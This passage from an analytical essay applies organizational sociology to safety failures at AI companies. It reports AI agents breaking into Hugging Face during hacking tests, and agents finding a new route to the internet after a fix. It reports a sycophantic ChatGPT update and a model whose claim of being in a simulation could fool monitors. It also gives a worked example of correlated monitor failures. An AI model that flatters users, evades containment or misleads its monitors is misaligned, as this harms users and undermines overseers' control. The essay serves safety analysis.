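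The effect of regulation is less clear. It gave some IBM developers a reason to act, but the Chinese shopping company treated it as a minimum to aim for. A law can probably have either effect, depending on how likely the firm thinks it is to be caught for violations.

### Getting used to warnings, and losing them on the way up

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about launching in cold weather. Rubber seals in the rocket boosters failed, and seven people died. The seals had shown damage on earlier flights that returned safely. Vaughan called the process behind the decision the "normalization of deviance". People notice something outside the expected limits, find a reason to accept it, and no disaster follows. The next time, they compare the problem with what they accepted before instead of with the original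 limit.

This idea only partly explains the alarms before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff may have become used to such incidents, but the known warnings covered only about two months, and responders took a service offline on July 5. The idea better explains why GG, an earlier ChatGPT version that Altman had publicly called too sycophantic, could seem normal after OpenAI withdrew a worse version.

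Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which an organization's structure keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Each department sees part of the problem, and summaries lose detail as they move up the hierarchy.

This describes very well what happened at OpenAI in early July 2026, when leaders did not know what on-call staff had already seen the agents do. The allegation that executives pressed employees to keep quiet about the German wiki is different and, if true, would be ordinary secrecy. A better reporting system would help with the first problem but would do little about executives who already knew and wanted to keep it secret.

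Reorganizations can make structural secrecy worse. The intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety teams, so some of its staff may have had the same trouble, but no public evidence links the missed alarms to a reorganization.

### Shared words with different meanings

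Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer offered a more optimistic account of disagreement in 1989. They studied a zoology museum in Berkeley where scientists, amateur collectors and trappers worked together for different reasons, using the same specimens, maps and standard forms. Star and Griesemer called these "boundary objects" because each group could use them in its own way while everyone still recognized them. Sharing these objects let people cooperate without first agreeing on what the work was for.

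A word or rating can also help teams act together when they weigh risks differently. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra changed the work of security, research and product staff without requiring them to agree on how much a cyberattack mattered compared with an annoyed customer. The rating was useful because OpenAI had tied specific requirements to it.

The word "acceptable" in Meta's chatbot standards had no such protection. If each team applied the word only to its own question, the shared wording made cooperation easier but led to a worse result, because everyone could approve the same document while meaning different things.

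After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in its test for when to call the police but broadened what the word covers. Keeping the word may have made the change easier to introduce. It also made the change harder for outsiders to notice, because the old and new standards use the same term.

The interview studies suggest that teams can easily share a vocabulary without agreeing on what counts as a risk. All the testers used the term "red teaming", and all the developers could answer a question about "AI safety". A company would learn more from asking each team which finding would make it stop a launch than from checking whether the teams use the same terms.

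### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in 1984 that certain accidents are "normal", meaning that they follow from the way a system works, even if they are rare. They are likely when the system's parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators could not tell what was happening inside the reactor.

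Anthropic's break-ins fit the first condition fairly well. Telling Claude it was in a simulation was reasonable if the test had no internet connection, but with the connection open, the instruction gave the model a reason to dismiss signs that its targets were real. The instruction and the connection were much more dangerous together than either alone. Similarly, each of the training changes behind the flattering ChatGPT update had looked harmless on its own.

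But people can use Perrow's theory to excuse too much. Anthropic believes that properly cutting off the internet would have prevented all four incidents it disclosed. Unforeseen interactions explain how OpenAI's ChatGPT update made the model flattering, but not why the company launched it after testers had days or weeks to object and some did.

Research on "high-reliability organizations" began from the observation that some organizations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organizations treat small irregularities as information, value maintenance and have people check one another's work. They spread responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who decides. They also investigate failures to improve the system, without treating blame as the main remedy.

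By this standard, OpenAI did badly in June 2026, when its on-call staff let the hacking test continue after an alarm. It did better in August, when it restricted work on Astra before it had a firm finding. But a high-reliability organization would have rehearsed for a Critical model long before one arrived. OpenAI's later rule on pausing after severe alerts is closer to what this research recommends.

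The two schools of thought disagree about adding safeguards. High-reliability researchers favour backups and cross-checks, while Perrow warned that every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. One IBM developer made the same point about using AI to check AI: "you are introducing another point of failure." Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent.

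Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of a model's dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action only 1% of the time. But suppose 5% of dangerous actions fool both, perhaps because both monitors believe the model when it writes that it is in a simulation. Each also misses about 5.3% of the remaining actions, independently of the other. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but the chance that both miss an action is now

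$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053$$

or about five times as high. A second monitor helps most if it looks at different evidence, such as network traffic instead of the model's reasoning. Kroll and colleagues side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system. They consider it better still to redesign the system so that the danger cannot arise, as OpenAI did when it removed live internet access from frontier training.

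### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating the mistakes that led to earlier disasters. They identify six recurring problems: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rushing, hostility to bad news, the assumption that a system is safe if its parts are, and pushing responsibility onto operators or users. They think companies focus too much on testing and improving models and too little on how people use the results.

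One objection is that AI is a different kind of technology. Engineers can check an aircraft's control system against a written specification, but developers train an AI model on examples, so they have no complete specification to check it against. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They recommend STAMP, a method in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for ways that control could fail, but they leave open whether it will work for AI without changes.

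Two further differences seem at least as important. An aircraft has a limited set of uses, whereas people ask ChatGPT for help with almost anything. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI agent can also look for a way around a repair. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within a day of the tests resuming, so methods designed for faults may underestimate the risk from such systems.

These differences weaken the case for copying engineering methods more than the case for copying the practices of well-run organizations. How a model works does not affect whether on-call staff tell the right manager about an alarm, or whether a tester can object without endangering their career. Robinson's complaint that OpenAI relied on trial and error is also about the company, and would apply to the maker of almost any dangerous product.

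Kroll and colleagues also point out that software companies already have a successful safety practice of their own. Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, use an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up that allowance, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but the culture discourages this by requiring a review afterwards.

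The creators of the practice wrote that the budget "removes the politics" from arguments between engineers and product developers. Kroll and colleagues think it moves the politics earlier, to when executives agree on the limit. Similarly, a company that decides before a launch how much worse a self-harm score may get has the argument early. OpenAI published no such limit when it released GPT-5.3 Instant despite a worse score.

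But an outage is unusually easy to manage with an error budget, because the company notices it within minutes and loses money for as long as it lasts. A chatbot can encourage someone's delusions for weeks without any engineer noticing, and the user may be a loyal customer throughout. Kroll and colleagues accept that an error budget depends on leaders caring about the goal, and that regulation may have to motivate them when they do not.

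The paper's definition of AI safety is also narrower than some companies'. It argues that the field should concentrate on harm that is already happening, and it rejects a focus on hypothetical future inventions. This is a reasonable complaint about neglected victims but a less convincing limit on what companies should study, since agents that evade human monitors were a fairly hypothetical worry until 2026. A frontier-safety team could accept nearly all of the paper's recommendations about organizations and still disagree about which harms to put first.

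### Definitions or incentives

A sceptic could reply that none of these ideas is necessary, because companies launch products to make money and the people who object lack the authority to stop them. On this view, saying that teams define risk differently is mostly a polite way of saying that the objectors were overruled.

One way to test this is to imagine that the people who made each decision had fully understood the objection but kept the same goals and powers. If they would probably have decided the same way, the definition was not the main problem.

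| Case | What happened | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI companions | An employee wrote that leaders had refused staff's request for parental controls | Authority |
| Meta's content standards | Several functions approved rules that outsiders found shocking | Probably definitions, if each function checked only its own question |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Testers had an unease they could not measure, and users liked the product | Both |
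| OpenAI's decision not to call police | The written test required an imminent threat, and plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team overruled investigators | Unresolved |
| Alarms before the Hugging Face break-in | Staff took an alarm for part of a hacking test | Definitions and poor communication |
| Astra | A written threshold led to restrictions on a valuable model | A definition with authority behind it |

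Meta's companions support the sceptic most clearly. The safety staff explained their objection plainly, and a better definition of risk would not have given them the power to insist. The clearest evidence against the sceptic is the Hugging Face alarms. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, so it had no launch to protect. Stopping the test would have meant losing some research time, but OpenAI stopped its tests promptly once staff understood what the agents had done.

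Neither explanation fully accounts for the Astra case. If incentives decided everything, OpenAI would have found a reason to rate the model lower. But the definition would have achieved little without a framework that required action and leaders willing to follow it. The recent break-in probably made them more willing.

The two explanations also overlap, because incentives influence which definitions a company adopts. Kroll and colleagues describe how American carmakers once promoted safety through "engineering, education and enforcement". Engineering meant better roads, and the other two meant better drivers, so the definition left out the car itself. This suited the manufacturers without anyone having to lie. Counting returning users as a sign that a chatbot is useful could have a similar effect, since it treats dependence as success.

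Definitions can also influence incentives. A trust-and-safety employee told Ali and colleagues that it "would have just changed everything" if the chief executive had made fairness one of the company's main measures. Staff could then have earned bonuses and promotions for reducing a harm, work that had previously only slowed them down. But they might also have learned to improve the number without reducing the harm.

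Authority seems to explain more than definitions do when leaders have heard an objection and rejected it. Definitions explain more about why many objections never reach leaders. A company that fixed only its definitions would produce clearer warnings, but the same people could still ignore them. If it gave its safety staff a veto without fixing the definitions, they might be measuring the wrong thing.

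The interviews may make incentives look more important than they are. Ethics staff and testers are more likely to remember the arguments they lost, and it is natural to blame a loss on power. Product managers, who are nearly absent from these studies, might recall that the same warnings were vague or that most of the predicted problems never occurred. Ali and colleagues did interview a director outside the ethics field, who said problems "rarely surface" at his well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, which is a reason to doubt his view, but he was only one interviewee.

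The studies are not entirely independent either. Andrew Smart of Google worked on both the 2023 interviews and *Unsafe at any AUC*, and the newer studies cite the older ones. Researchers who expect to find a gap between official policy and actual practice, which sociologists call decoupling, may be more likely to notice one.

### Few researchers have seen inside the leading companies

Few studies observe work inside the companies that build the most capable models, and this is the largest gap in the research. The IBM developers worked at one large firm, whose agents answer customers and repair computer systems. Gao and colleagues studied people who adapt existing models, and Ren and colleagues recruited only in China. The firms in the 2023 study each had about 6,000 employees or more, a size that would have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic at the time.

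Interviews are hard to get. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or their companies' legal advice, and four who accepted would not let the researchers record them. People with the most sensitive knowledge are probably the least likely to take part, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers over how they handled information may have made its staff more reluctant to talk.

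None of these studies asked product, security, trust-and-safety and frontier-safety staff to assess the same finding and compared their answers. An outsider could do this with invented cases, without seeing company secrets. Watching real launch meetings would be more informative, and should include launches that went well, because journalists and courts mostly examine the failures. OpenAI's agreement with outside assessors lets them work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, but nobody has announced a similar arrangement for studying how its teams argue.
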